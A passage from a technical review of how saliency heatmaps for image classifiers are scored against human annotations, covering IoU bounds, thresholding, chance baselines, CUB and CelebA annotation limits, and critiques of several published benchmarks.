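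With a threshold of 5, the warbler region is exactly the two beak cells and the IoU is 1. With a threshold of 1, the region also includes the 40 leaf cells and the IoU falls to 2/42, or about 0.05. The two results differ only because of the threshold, since IoU doesn't depend on how the scores vary within the region.

The sizes of the two regions also limit the score. The shared area cannot exceed the smaller region, and the combined area cannot be less than the larger one, so

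$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(|R|, |M|)}{\max(|R|, |M|)}$$

If a mask covers 2% of the image and the binarized heatmap covers 10%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.2, even if the highlighted region contains the whole mask. *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification* (2023) counts a localization as correct when IoU is above 0.2, so this heatmap would fail wherever the highlighted region was.

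The limit also lowers scores when the highlighted region is too small. *Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025) reports mean IoU on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. Grad-CAM scored 0.161 and Score-CAM, a related method, scored 0.160. Methods that score individual pixels did far worse, with 0.062 for guided backpropagation, 0.038 for Integrated Gradients and 0.000 for LRP. Their heatmaps are often scattered bright dots, and dots that cover 1% of the image cannot score above 0.04 against a bird that fills a quarter of it. The gap may therefore be due more to this scatter than to whether the methods found the right features.

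Scoring against a mask of the whole object similarly penalizes a heatmap that marks only the decisive part. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* notes that critics have faulted CAM for focusing on small discriminative parts. This focus is a defect if the task is to outline the object, but it may correctly explain the classifier's decision. Kim and colleagues showed this conflict using their own method, CALM. Its heatmaps for single bird species localized birds with a score of 52.5%. Combining the heatmaps for all 200 species raised the score to 65.4%, although the combined heatmap no longer shows what distinguishes one species from another.

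### Choosing the threshold

Costa, Moura and Alvim (2026), in *How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method*, tried several thresholds on a Grad-CAM heatmap of a chihuahua, drawing a box around the remaining pixels each time. The highest IoUs were 0.836 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.823 at 0.2. They found that the best threshold differs between images and between methods.

One solution is to keep the same percentage of pixels in every heatmap. *Cascade Learning* does this so that all regions have equal area and differ only in where they lie. If we keep the top 10% of the warbler heatmap, the region contains the two beak cells and eight leaf cells, for an IoU of 0.2.

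*SHAMSUL* (2023), a study of chest X-rays, uses Otsu's method, which splits the scores into a high and a low group to maximize the variance between the groups. It needs no masks, but it can be very sensitive to small changes in the scores. On the warbler heatmap, it separates the beak from everything else, and the IoU is 1. If the leaf cells scored 3 instead of 2, it would group the leaves with the beak, and the IoU would drop to 0.05.

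The protocol of Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas reads its thresholds from the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the heatmap's scores. The CDF $F(t)$ gives the share of pixels with a score of at most $t$. They took the idea from Network Dissection, which keeps the most active locations. If their thresholds work in the same way, keeping a share $q$ of the pixels means setting

$$\tau_q = F^{-1}(1-q)$$

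They tried ten values of $q$. The paper's text gives the range as 0.01% to 0.1%, but its table of chosen values runs from 0.01 to 0.1 with no percent sign. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the first range would keep 5 to 50 pixels and the second about 500 to 5,000. The second is more plausible because their best-scoring heatmaps cover features as large as hair and skin.

They estimated the CDF in two ways. The individual version uses a separate CDF for each heatmap, which keeps the same share of pixels in every heatmap. The set version pools heatmaps built from the same internal features, such as the same filters, and applies one threshold to all of them. For example, with $q = 0.1$ and two heatmaps of 100 pixels each, one strong and one weak, the individual version keeps 10 pixels of each. The set version keeps the 20 highest of all 200 pixels, which might be 18 from the strong heatmap and 2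 from the weak one.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas report that the set version covers the marked parts better. This may be because the individual version's size limit gives every photograph a region of the same area, whether the part is large, small or out of view, whereas the set version's area varies with the strength of the response. However, the set version works only if the evaluator has not already divided each heatmap by its own maximum.

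They then compared the interpretation methods, using the threshold that gave each one the best coverage. These thresholds differed greatly. For the ResNet50 network trained on birds, the threshold was 0.1 for VEBI and 0.01 for ProtoPNet, so VEBI kept ten times the share of pixels. Ten of the eighteen chosen thresholds lie at one end of the range they searched, including five of the six for the topic method. Better thresholds may exist outside that range, and the limited search may have hurt the topic method most.

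They do not mention using separate images to choose the thresholds, either in their account of the search or in the supplement, which lists the other training settings. If they used the same images for choosing and for scoring, the scores are somewhat too high. With only ten candidates and many images, this excess is probably small, but it could change the order of methods whose scores are close. *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization* (2019) kept the two steps separate, choosing a threshold for each class on 20% of its 880 annotated images, with five-fold cross-validation. Even with separate images, the score is a best case, because the threshold that determines the heatmap's outline is chosen to match the annotators' masks.

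### Scores that need no threshold

Instead of choosing one threshold, an evaluator can use all of them. For each threshold $\tau$, with $R_\tau$ as the region above it,

$$P(\tau) = \frac{|R_\tau \cap M|}{|R_\tau|}, \qquad Q(\tau) = \frac{|R_\tau \cap M|}{|M|}$$

where $P$ is the precision and $Q$ the recall. Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces a curve of precision against recall. Kim and colleagues use the area under this curve, pixel average precision (PxAP), where they have masks. *LEMON* (2026) computes the same kind of score on chest X-rays, against ellipses that radiologists drew around findings. It also reports the average IoU over a range of percentiles, which still includes regions much larger or smaller than the mask.

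The warbler heatmap has an average precision of 1 because both beak cells rank above every other cell. Average precision depends only on the order of the pixels within an image, so it doesn't reflect that 80% of the heat lies on the leaves. The energy-based pointing game gives the same heatmap 0.2. The more suitable score depends on what the heatmap's values mean. Integrated Gradients divides a change in the network's output among the pixels, so it is meaningful that 80% of the total lies on the leaves. Grad-CAM's values have no such interpretation, so their order may be the only thing worth scoring.

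The size of the marked region does not cap average precision for full-resolution heatmaps, but it does for coarse ones. If a beak fills a quarter of a single grid cell and the software gives the whole cell one value, precision cannot exceed 0.25. The same limit applies to the energy-based pointing game.

When people have drawn only boxes, Kim and colleagues put a tight box around each connected piece of the region at every threshold. An image counts as correct if any of these boxes reaches the required IoU with a marked box, which is generous because one good threshold is enough. Kim and colleagues then average the results for IoU requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

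A third approach measures the distance between the heatmap and the mask without binarizing the heatmap. Costa and colleagues compared twelve distances. One of them, based on the weighted Jaccard coefficient, extends IoU to graded values. With $h_i$ for the heatmap's value at pixel $i$ and $m_i$ for the mask's, it equals

$$D = \frac{\sum_i |h_i - m_i|}{\sum_i \max(h_i, m_i)}$$

If we divide the warbler heatmap by 10, the differences add up to 8 and the maxima to 10, so the distance is 0.8.

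*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) uses the mean absolute error between a heatmap and a graded mask, in which a pixel's value reflects how many of ten annotators selected it. When the marked region is small, this measure favours empty heatmaps. The rescaled warbler heatmap has an error of 0.08 because 40 leaf cells are each off by 0.2. A heatmap of zeros has a lower error, 0.02, because it is wrong only on the two beak cells.

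Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences, has the same bias. In Costa and colleagues' experiment, Manhattan distance and correlation distance best matched people's preferences. But the experiment used 17 photographs of chihuahuas, in which the dog often fills much of the frame, so the bias may not have shown. Costa and colleagues say they are looking for resemblance to human perception, and Mohseni and colleagues say their benchmark does not measure fidelity to the model.

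### Weighted average IoU

A single IoU belongs to one heatmap and one part. To summarize a method over many photographs, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas defined the weighted average IoU (WAIoU). For part $j$ and method $z$, they keep only the heatmaps whose IoU exceeds a second threshold, $\tau_{\text{iou}}$. If $n_j^z$ heatmaps qualify, their mean IoU receives a weight equal to the method's share of all qualifying heatmaps, counted over every method $z'$ in the comparison:

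$$\text{WAIoU}_j^z = \frac{n_j^z}{\sum_{z'} n_j^{z'}} \cdot \frac{1}{n_j^z} \sum_{p} \text{IoU}_j^z[p] = \frac{\sum_p \text{IoU}_j^z[p]}{\sum_{z'} n_j^{z'}}$$

The weight is meant to favour methods that find the part often. Suppose method A has qualifying IoUs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and method B has one of 0.9. Four heatmaps qualify in total, so A scores 1.8/4 = 0.45 and B scores 0.9/4 = 0.225. A scores higher despite its lower mean IoU (0.6 against 0.9).

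Adding a method C with four qualifying heatmaps raises the denominator to 8 and halves the scores of A and B to 0.225 and 0.1125, although neither method has changed. If C's four IoUs are all 0.5, C scores 2/8 = 0.25 and ranks first, even though its mean IoU is the lowest of the three.

Adding a method does not change the order of the others, since they all share a denominator, but changing $\tau_{\text{iou}}$ can. If only IoUs above 0.65 qualify, A and B each have one qualifying heatmap, and B leads by 0.45 to 0.35.

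Two equally good methods may therefore have a WAIoU of 0.45 in one paper and 0.225 in another because they were compared with different methods. Comparisons within a paper have the same problem, since the denominator differs for each part and each network. A method may score lower on beaks than on tails only because the other methods found more beaks. Dividing the sum by the number of photographs that show the part would remove this dependence on the other methods. With ten such photographs, A would score 0.18 and B 0.09.

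The protocol also labels each heatmap with the part that gives the highest IoU, which favours parts similar in size to the region. For example, a region covering 8% of a face image might contain all of an eye (1% of the image) and a quarter of the hair (5% of the image, out of 20%). The IoU is 1/8, or 0.125, for the eye and 5/23, or 0.22, for the hair. The protocol therefore labels the heatmap "hair", even though the region covers the eye completely.

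### Turning points into regions

All of these scores need a marked region, but many datasets mark a part with a single point. CUB, for example, marks one pixel in the middle of each of 15 bird parts and doesn't record the part's size or shape.

The simplest way to turn a point into a region is to draw a circle around it, but the radius then affects every score. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a circle with a radius of 16 pixels covers 1.6% of the image, and one with a radius of 32 covers 6.4%. If the binarized heatmap covers 10% of the image, the highest possible IoU is 0.16 with the smaller circle and 0.64 with the larger one. Circles around neighbouring points, such as the eye and the beak, may also overlap, in which case any heat in the overlap counts for both.

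Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, instead divide the bird's bounding box into Voronoi cells, assigning every pixel to the nearest part point. They did this because they had no outlines of the parts, wanted to avoid the errors of automatic segmentation, and wanted to include heat that falls slightly outside the bird. The area outside the box is a sixteenth region, called context, so the score can show when a network uses the background.

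Voronoi cells don't need a radius, but their sizes depend on the spacing of the points. An isolated tail point gets a large cell full of background, while the crowded points on the head get small ones. If a part is out of view and has no point, the neighbouring cells expand to cover the space.

Qi and colleagues then compute the share of heat $S_p$ in each region, averaged over images, and the entropy of those shares:

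$$H = -\sum_p S_p \log S_p$$

The entropy is 0 if all the heat falls in one region and, with natural logarithms, about 2.77 if it spreads evenly over all 16. It measures how concentrated a heatmap is, so nobody has to decide which region is correct. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a feature spanning several regions scores poorly.

Hand-drawn masks avoid these problems but take more work to make. Annotators also have to judge where the borders go, for example where a bird's breast ends and its belly begins.

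### Chance baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a heatmap containing no information about the network would get. The expected scores for a random heatmap can be calculated from the size of the mask. The table lists them for masks covering 2% and 30% of the image, along with the best possible scores. The IoU row assumes that the binarized region covers 10% of the image.

| Score | Random, 2% mask | Best, 2% mask | Random, 30% mask | Best, 30% mask |
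|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.02 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.02 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Average precision | about 0.02 | 1 | about 0.30 | 1 |
| IoU | about 0.02 | 0.20 | about 0.08 | 0.33 |

An IoU of 0.15 is therefore most of the way to the limit for the small mask but less than halfway for the large one. A pointing score of 0.30 is excellent for the small mask but no better than chance for the large one.

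An even simpler baseline is to mark the entire image, which works better for large objects because its IoU equals the share of the image that the object fills. If the birds in *Attention Lattice Adapter*'s test fill more than 16.1% of the image on average, this baseline would beat Grad-CAM's IoU of 0.161.

Random heatmaps are too weak a baseline, since even the centred blob that rivalled Grad-CAM would usually score higher. In research on predicting where people look in pictures, *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) found a blob in the centre of the frame "surprisingly powerful", although it ignores the content. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) stretches the blob to the proportions of the image, which improves its score slightly. For small parts such as beaks, a stronger baseline would be the average position of that part in other photographs.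 In aligned portraits, for example, the average nose mask would probably overlap well with every nose.

*A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric* (2017) shows that some measures of gaze prediction rank a centred blob above a real prediction. Shuffled metrics correct this by using the places where people looked in other pictures as negative examples. An evaluator of CNN heatmaps could similarly score each heatmap against its own mask and against masks from other photographs, and take the difference. A centred blob would score about the same on both, so the difference would be near zero.

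An edge filter tests for a different shortcut. It marks sudden changes in brightness in the photograph without using a network. When a photograph shows a sharp bird against a blurred background, most of the edges fall inside the mask, so the filter can score well on the energy-based pointing game. If a method like guided backpropagation scores no higher than the filter, the photograph alone could account for its score.

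Baselines need the same treatment as the methods. If each method uses its best threshold, the blob and the edge filter should too, and a coarse method such as Grad-CAM should be compared with random values on an equally coarse grid. Stassin also uses dummy methods to test the scores themselves, checking whether metrics rank explanation methods reliably. If a centred blob scores higher than a method that has passed other tests, the score probably reflects how the photographs are composed.

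## Tests on photographs with human-marked bird and face parts

Every score in the previous section requires photographs whose parts people have already marked. Researchers often use two public collections, CUB-200-2011 for birds and CelebA for faces. The annotators' choice of parts and their care in marking them limit what a score can mean.

### Points and attributes on birds

For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected photographs from Flickr and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter them. This left 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 60 for most species. Five workers clicked on the position of each of 15 bird parts or recorded that it was out of sight, and the dataset stores the median position. Workers also drew a box around each bird and answered 28 questions about its colours, patterns and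 shapes. The answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 of them for belly colour.

Wah and colleagues caution that part locations and attributes are more prone to error and subjective judgement than species labels. The official release includes hand-drawn masks of whole birds, as *Learning Foreground-Background Segmentation from Improved Layered GANs* (2021) notes, but no masks of their parts. *Improving Few-Shot Part Segmentation using Coarse Supervision* (2022) added pixel-level labels for ten kinds of part, but only in 299 photographs, or 2.5% of the dataset. *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* (2024) suggests replacing hand marking with automatic segmentation, although it calls full automation challenging. Automatic masks would also add the segmentation model's mistakes to the reference. The original points are still used, for example to score prototypes in *Personalized Interpretability*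 (2025).

Two other properties of the dataset affect what a network can learn from it. Bird and background are probably not independent, because species live in different habitats, as *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) points out. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also warns that the dataset's photographs overlap with ImageNet, a large collection that researchers commonly use to pretrain networks, so a pretrained network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

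CUB-70 covers 70 of the 200 species in the full dataset. It would contain roughly 4,100 photographs at the full dataset's average of 59 per species. The full dataset has no part masks, so computing an IoU for a beak or a wing on CUB-70 requires either masks from another source or regions built from the points.

### Attributes and masks on faces

CelebA consists of celebrity photographs labeled with yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or blond hair, and a few marked points, including the corners of the mouth. CelebAMask-HQ adds masks for parts such as hair, eyes, mouth, nose and skin.

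Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) note in *Explanation Alignment* that the skin region in these annotations contains the smaller facial parts, so a heatmap that peaks on the mouth also scores a hit for skin. They also report that people with black hair in CelebA are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. Hair colour can therefore help predict smiling in this dataset, but a person asked to mark a smile would not outline the hair.

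### Three interpretation methods on six networks

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas trained three CNN architectures (VGG19, DenseNet121 and ResNet50) to identify the 70 bird species and, separately, to perform a two-class task on CelebAMask-HQ. For each of the six combinations, they compared their adapted versions of VEBI, the topic method and ProtoPNet by weighted average IoU, the score that depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

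VEBI came first on four of the six combinations of model and dataset: DenseNet121 and ResNet50 on birds, and VGG19 and ResNet50 on faces. On those four, it also had the best coverage for the larger number of individual parts. In their conclusion, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas write that VEBI outperforms the other methods on both datasets and the architectures they considered, without mentioning that it did not lead on VGG19 for birds or DenseNet121 for faces.

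VEBI's lead on four of the six combinations is not strong evidence that it is better in general. If the three methods were equally good and luck decided the leader each time, one of them would lead on four or more combinations about 30% of the time. This calculation ignores the size of VEBI's lead, but it also treats the six results as independent, even though three networks share each dataset.

The topic method did poorly on birds and was competitive with the other methods only on faces. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas infer that it suits coarse tasks better than fine-grained ones. That may be right, but the two tasks also differed in their marked parts and in their numbers of classes and topics (70 and 300 for birds, two and 20 for faces).

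### Heat on the leaves

The supplement to the same paper shows the heatmaps with the highest and lowest IoU for each method. On birds, the best-scoring heatmaps cover the whole bird or some of its parts, and the worst-scoring ones cover foliage. On faces, the best cover noses, lips, hair or skin, and the worst cover the background.

Even the worst-scoring heatmaps may be correct explanations. If a heatmap highlights the leaves, either the network used the bird and the explanation is wrong, or the network used the leaves and the explanation is right. The second is a real possibility in CUB because species are associated with particular habitats.

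Scoring more photographs does not solve this problem. Suppose a network relies on the bird in a share $a$ of the photographs and on the background in the rest, and a method identifies the right one of the two in a share $e$ of cases, whichever it is. The share of heatmaps that fall on the bird is then

$$b = ae + (1-a)(1-e)$$

If 80% of the heatmaps fall on the bird, the network may always use the bird while the method is right 80% of the time ($a = 1$, $e = 0.8$), or the network may use the bird in 80% of the photographs while the method is always right ($a = 0.8$, $e = 1$). Many values in between also fit, such as $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.875$. More photographs give a more precise estimate of $b$, but one equation still can't determine both $a$ and $e$.

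Finding $a$ requires an experiment on the network, because even accurate annotation masks cannot provide it. For the photographs with the lowest scores, an evaluator could replace the foliage, leave the bird unchanged, and check whether the predicted species changes. If it doesn't, the heatmaps that highlight the foliage are probably wrong.

### Species that differ in only a few parts

A mask of the whole bird, or of all its parts, includes regions that cannot help distinguish one species from another. Kim and colleagues limited the reference mask to parts that differ between two species. They took the two species' annotated attributes, discarded the shared ones, and mapped each remaining attribute to one of seven body parts. For the fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, for example, the differing parts are the head and the wing. To turn the marked points into a mask, they assigned each pixel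 to the nearest part and kept the pixels of the differing parts. They used all 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three parts, about 1% of the 19,900 possible pairs.

For each photograph of either species, a method produces one heatmap for class $A$ and one for class $B$, and the evaluator takes the absolute difference $|s^A - s^B|$ at every pixel. Evidence shared by both species, such as a generic bird shape, should cancel out, and what remains should fall on the parts that differ. The score is pixel average precision, calculated for each pair of species and then averaged over pairs.

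The advantage of this design over scoring single heatmaps is that a method must respond to the class to do well. A method that always highlights the middle of the picture produces the same heatmap for both classes, so the difference between them is zero everywhere and the method can score no better than chance.

Kim and colleagues compared existing methods with CALM, their modification of class activation mapping. CALM changes the last layers of the network to compute a probability $p(y, z \mid x)$ for each class $y$ and cue location $z$ in an image $x$. The heatmap for a class shows these probabilities, which add up to the network's probability for that class. Kim and colleagues trained CALM in two ways. In expectation-maximization (EM), the network repeatedly estimates where the cue is and then learns from that estimate. The other method maximizes the marginal likelihood (ML), which sums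 over all locations.

| Method | 1 part differs (31 pairs) | 2 parts differ (64 pairs) | 3 parts differ (96 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.0 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.0 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| CAM | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| CALM, trained by ML | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| CALM, trained by EM | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 |

The scores are percentages, and even the best method is far from 100. It is hard to say how far any method is above chance, because the published table has no row for a random heatmap, which would score about the percentage of pixels that the mask covers. If the seven parts divided up the whole image, three of them would cover 43% on average and every method would be below chance in the third column, so the regions are probably smaller than that. Scores generally rise from left to right at least partly because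 the masks get larger.

CALM's lead over CAM also combines the effects of a different heatmap and a differently trained network. CALM's two versions, EM and ML, define the heatmap in the same way but score 7.0 points apart, so a change in training can affect the score more than switching from CAM to the better version of CALM did, which added 4.7 points. The two versions also differ in bird recognition accuracy, which is 71.8% for EM and 59.6% for ML, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary network.

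Rescaling may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues scale CAM and gradient heatmaps to between 0 and 1. If they did this before subtracting, as their formula implies, the difference can highlight the wrong part. For example, if the raw heatmap has 4 on the head and 2 on the wing for species $A$, 2 on both for species $B$, and 0 elsewhere for each, the raw difference is 2 on the head and 0 on the wing. After rescaling, $A$ has 1 on the head and 0.5 on the wing while $B$ has 1 on both, so the difference is 0 on the head and 0.5 on the wing. CALM's values are already probabilities, so they don't need rescaling.

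### Does the network use the annotated difference?

The class-pair test assumes that if two species' attributes differ only for the head, a network tells them apart by their heads. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call their masks estimates of the true cue locations. The assumption could easily fail for the crow and the cormorant. Brandt's cormorant is a seabird with a long neck and webbed feet, and people often photograph it on rocks by the sea. A network could recognise it from its outline or from the water, neither of which the head and wing regions include. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the water would then get a very low score.

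The network may also need only one of the differing parts. Suppose the head and the wing are the same size and together cover 10% of the image, and the network uses only the head. A faithful difference map has all its heat on the head, so precision is 1 for the first half of the mask and 0.1 once the wing is included, which gives an average precision of about 0.55. A less faithful heatmap that also highlighted the wing would score higher.

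Attributes can be wrong for a particular photograph too, because they describe the species. A branch may hide the wing, or the light may make a dark crown look pale. Separating 200 species also doesn't specifically require the network to learn the one contrast the evaluator picked.

The class-pair masks mark features that annotators consider informative for telling two species apart. They are a better reference than the whole bird, because a feature shared by both species cannot explain why the network prefers one of them. However, we still don't know whether the network relies on the marked features. This could be tested by replacing the head of a photographed crow with a cormorant's and measuring how much the gap between the two class scores changes, then doing the same with the wing and the background. The pairs in which the marked parts account for most of the change would form a more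 trustworthy test set.

### Eight datasets and two kinds of reference

Classifiers are used on many subjects besides birds and faces. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembled eight datasets and tested six explanation methods on them: Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, occlusion and RISE. The table shows the lowest and highest mean IoU among the six methods on one network, ResNet-18.

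| Task | Reference region | Mean IoU, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | marked by annotators | 0.13–0.34 |
| Natural or urban scene | marked by annotators | 0.36–0.54 |
| Lung nodule in a CT scan | outlined by radiologists | 0.10–0.15 |
| Pancreatic tumour in a CT scan | outlined by a medical student and a radiologist | 0.06–0.12 |
| Prohibited item in an X-ray of luggage | boxed by security inspectors | 0.12–0.17 |
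| Breed of cat or dog | the whole animal | 0.16–0.19 |
| Action | extracted foreground | 0.40–0.44 |
| Everyday object | the whole object | 0.50–0.54 |

In the last three datasets, nobody marked the parts of each image that explain its label. Zhang and colleagues use the foreground instead, reasoning that people would point to the animal or object. This reference is easy to obtain, but if a network identifies a breed by its ears, even a perfect heatmap gets a low score.

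The scores depend far more on the dataset than on the method, except in the gender task. This is partly because nodules and tumours are small, which limits the IoU that a coarse heatmap can reach. But target size doesn't explain why pets score so much lower than everyday objects when the reference is the whole object in both. Breed classifiers may concentrate on small parts, or the methods may work worse on those classifiers, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

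On the gender task, the measures conflict sharply. Zhang and colleagues also ran an insertion test, the only measure that involved running the network. They added pixels to a blank image, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence rose. On ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients had the highest IoU (0.344) but the lowest insertion score (0.363). Grad-CAM had an IoU of only 0.130 but an insertion score of 0.688. RISE did well on both, with 0.342 and 0.845. The insertion test probably hurts Integrated Gradients because a few scattered dots on a blank background are unlike anything in the training data. Still, anyone who chose a method by IoU alone would have picked the one with the lowest insertion score.

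The ranking of methods also changes between benchmarks. In the bird comparison from *Attention Lattice Adapter*, Grad-CAM's IoU was about four times that of Integrated Gradients, but in the gender task, Integrated Gradients scored more than two and a half times as high as Grad-CAM. The two benchmarks used different thresholds, networks and images, any of which could have caused the reversal.

Readers should use the paper's results table instead of its commentary. Zhang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM tends to do better on the two sets of CT scans, but in their table it has the lowest mean IoU of all six methods on those sets, with both networks.

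The pancreas scans also show how a faithful heatmap can score poorly. The healthy scans and those with tumours come from different archives, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this could introduce unintended biases. A network might learn to distinguish the archives, for example by differences in contrast, instead of detecting tumours. A faithful heatmap for that network could highlight any part of the scan. The low IoU might therefore reflect a problem with the classifier, although small tumours would also produce low scores.

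### Asking people which heatmap they prefer

Masks record where people think the important parts are. Costa and colleagues also asked people to judge the heatmaps directly. First, 50 people drew boxes around the dogs in the study's 17 chihuahua photographs. A second group of 50 then saw nine heatmaps for each photograph, in random positions and without the methods' names, and chose one. This produced 850 votes, so a method would receive about 94 if everyone chose at random.

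Score-CAM received the most human votes, 174, followed by two related methods, SS-CAM with 129 and IS-CAM with 128. All three run the network on altered copies of the image instead of using gradients. Costa and colleagues note that Grad-CAM, a popular method, came last with 54.

That result probably understates how much people liked Grad-CAM's heatmaps. X-Grad-CAM, another of the nine methods, had exactly the same distances to the annotations as Grad-CAM on every measure for all 17 photographs, and Costa and colleagues suspect a software bug. The two methods' heatmaps were therefore almost certainly identical, so people who liked them had to split their votes between two copies. Together the copies received 109 votes, which would be fourth place.

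A bigger limitation is that the question was about the dog. Participants chose the heatmap that "best explained the most important parts of the chihuahua", and they had no information about the network from which to judge what it relied on. Costa and colleagues also removed the three photographs that the network had misclassified, where a faithful heatmap is perhaps most likely to surprise people. Their May 2026 experiment therefore measures plausibility, as they intended.

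### One method on three equally accurate networks

Evaluators have used the agreement between heatmaps and masks to grade explanation methods, but Bang and colleagues also use it to grade networks. They call a network's average agreement its explanation alignment and measure it with both IoU and the pointing game.

One experiment compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the part masks from CelebAMask-HQ for three networks trained to detect smiles in CelebA. The networks had the same design and the same training set, in which hair colour was unrelated to smiling.

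| Network | Accuracy | Peak on mouth | Peak on nose | IoU, mouth | IoU, nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Bang and colleagues conclude that A relies on the mouth, B on the nose and C on both. They point out that knowing this could be useful, for instance when choosing a network for people who wear masks.

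The IoU with the mouth ranges from 0.02 to 0.31 across the rows of the table, even though every row uses the same method, photographs, masks and network design. An evaluator would think Grad-CAM worked well on smiles after testing only network A, but would think it failed after testing only network B. When ProtoPNet is compared with VEBI on a separately trained network, the training run alone could produce a gap this large.

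Bang and colleagues' interpretation depends on Grad-CAM being right. They did not cover or edit the mouths to see whether network A's predictions changed more than network B's. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse and the nose and mouth are next to each other, so moving the peak by a single cell could make a network that relies on the mouth appear to rely on the nose.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas use the score to grade explanation methods, which is valid only if the networks rely on the marked parts. Bang and colleagues use it to grade the networks instead, so they have to assume that the heatmaps are faithful. The score doesn't provide evidence for either assumption, so each use needs outside evidence for the one it makes.

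Bang and colleagues found similar results on a larger scale when they computed alignment for 195 ImageNet classifiers, using the dataset's bounding boxes. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM on the 150 networks that contain convolutional layers. They therefore advise comparing networks only with the same explanation method. Using the same method is still not enough when the networks have different designs, because gradient heatmaps for vision transformers often consist of rectangular patches, which lowers their scores regardless of what the networks use. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered much less, since their rankings of the networks had a correlation of 0.90.

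Neither high alignment nor high accuracy guaranteed the other. For example, a network can use the part of an image that shows an apple and still misclassify it by relying only on colour. Alignment on ImageNet also did not predict how well a network's features transferred to CIFAR-100, a set of small images, given only one example per class.

### Where annotation scores are useful

The strongest argument for annotation scores is practical. They use real photographs, with the clutter, odd poses and bad light common in everyday use, and they don't require anyone to remove or paint over part of the picture. Marking the points in CUB took up to 884,000 individual judgements (11,788 photographs, 15 parts and five workers), but researchers have been reusing the annotations since 2011. Scoring another method requires only its heatmaps, with no retraining or new annotators.

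They can also reveal a problem that nobody has thought to look for. Bang and colleagues demonstrated this by exaggerating CelebA's association between hair and smiling. They kept only people with black or blond hair and made the combinations that fit the pattern, such as black hair with a smile, outnumber the others by 100 to 1 in the training set and 10 to 1 in the test set. A network trained on this data reached 93.6% accuracy on that test set, compared with 91.8% for a network trained on balanced data, so comparing their accuracy would not have exposed the bias.

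The biased network's Grad-CAM heatmap never peaked on the mouth, while the balanced network's did in 26.3% of the photographs. The IoU was 0.005 for the biased network and 0.175 for the balanced one. An auditor needs only a mask of the mouth to notice this and doesn't have to suspect hair colour beforehand, whereas testing for the bias through accuracy requires guessing which groups to compare.

However, a low score is not a very precise warning. The balanced network's heatmaps also peaked outside the mouth in nearly three quarters of the photographs, often because they covered the cheeks and eyes, which change when people smile. An auditor who tested only that network might have wrongly flagged it, and Bang and colleagues don't give a score below which a network should count as suspicious. Comparing several networks with the same method, as they did, makes a low score easier to recognise.

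A low score also doesn't show what the network used instead. Some of the biased network's heatmaps covered hair or eyebrows, but better evidence came from a test set in which hair colour and smiling were unrelated. On that set, the biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2%, while the balanced network's was 92.4%. The drop shows that the biased network relied on hair colour or on something correlated with it in these photographs, such as eyebrow colour or skin tone. Telling these apart would require changing only the hair colour in a photograph.

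## Tests with features planted in photographs

In the biased smile classifier, nobody could separate hair colour from the other features that went with it, because the photographs determined which features occurred together. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a feature, such as a watermark, in ordinary photographs and choosing which ones get it.

A network may not use a planted feature. If every warbler photograph has a watermark and no other photograph does, a network could reach 99% accuracy from the watermark, the bird or both, and a heatmap that highlights the bird might be right. Experimenters therefore weaken the original link between image and label, so that a network can reach high accuracy only by using the planted feature.

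### Labels decided by a coin toss

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, are a different team from the one that devised class activation mapping. They start with photographs of two classes, keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then alter the photographs according to the new labels. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

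$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.8$, a network that recognises the birds perfectly is right 80% of the time. With $r = 0.5$, the birds carry no information about the labels, so recognising them gives only 50% accuracy. Any expected accuracy above $p^*$ must come from the planted feature. A network guessing at random on 200 test images would get 190 or more right less than once in $10^{43}$ attempts, so luck is not a realistic explanation for such a score.

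Zhou and colleagues used CUB only to find the four pairs of bird species that a trained network confused most often. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. They didn't need part annotations, because they checked the explanations against the region they had altered.

They used five alterations that could slip into a real dataset by accident:

- blur outside a central circle
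- a dimmed centre
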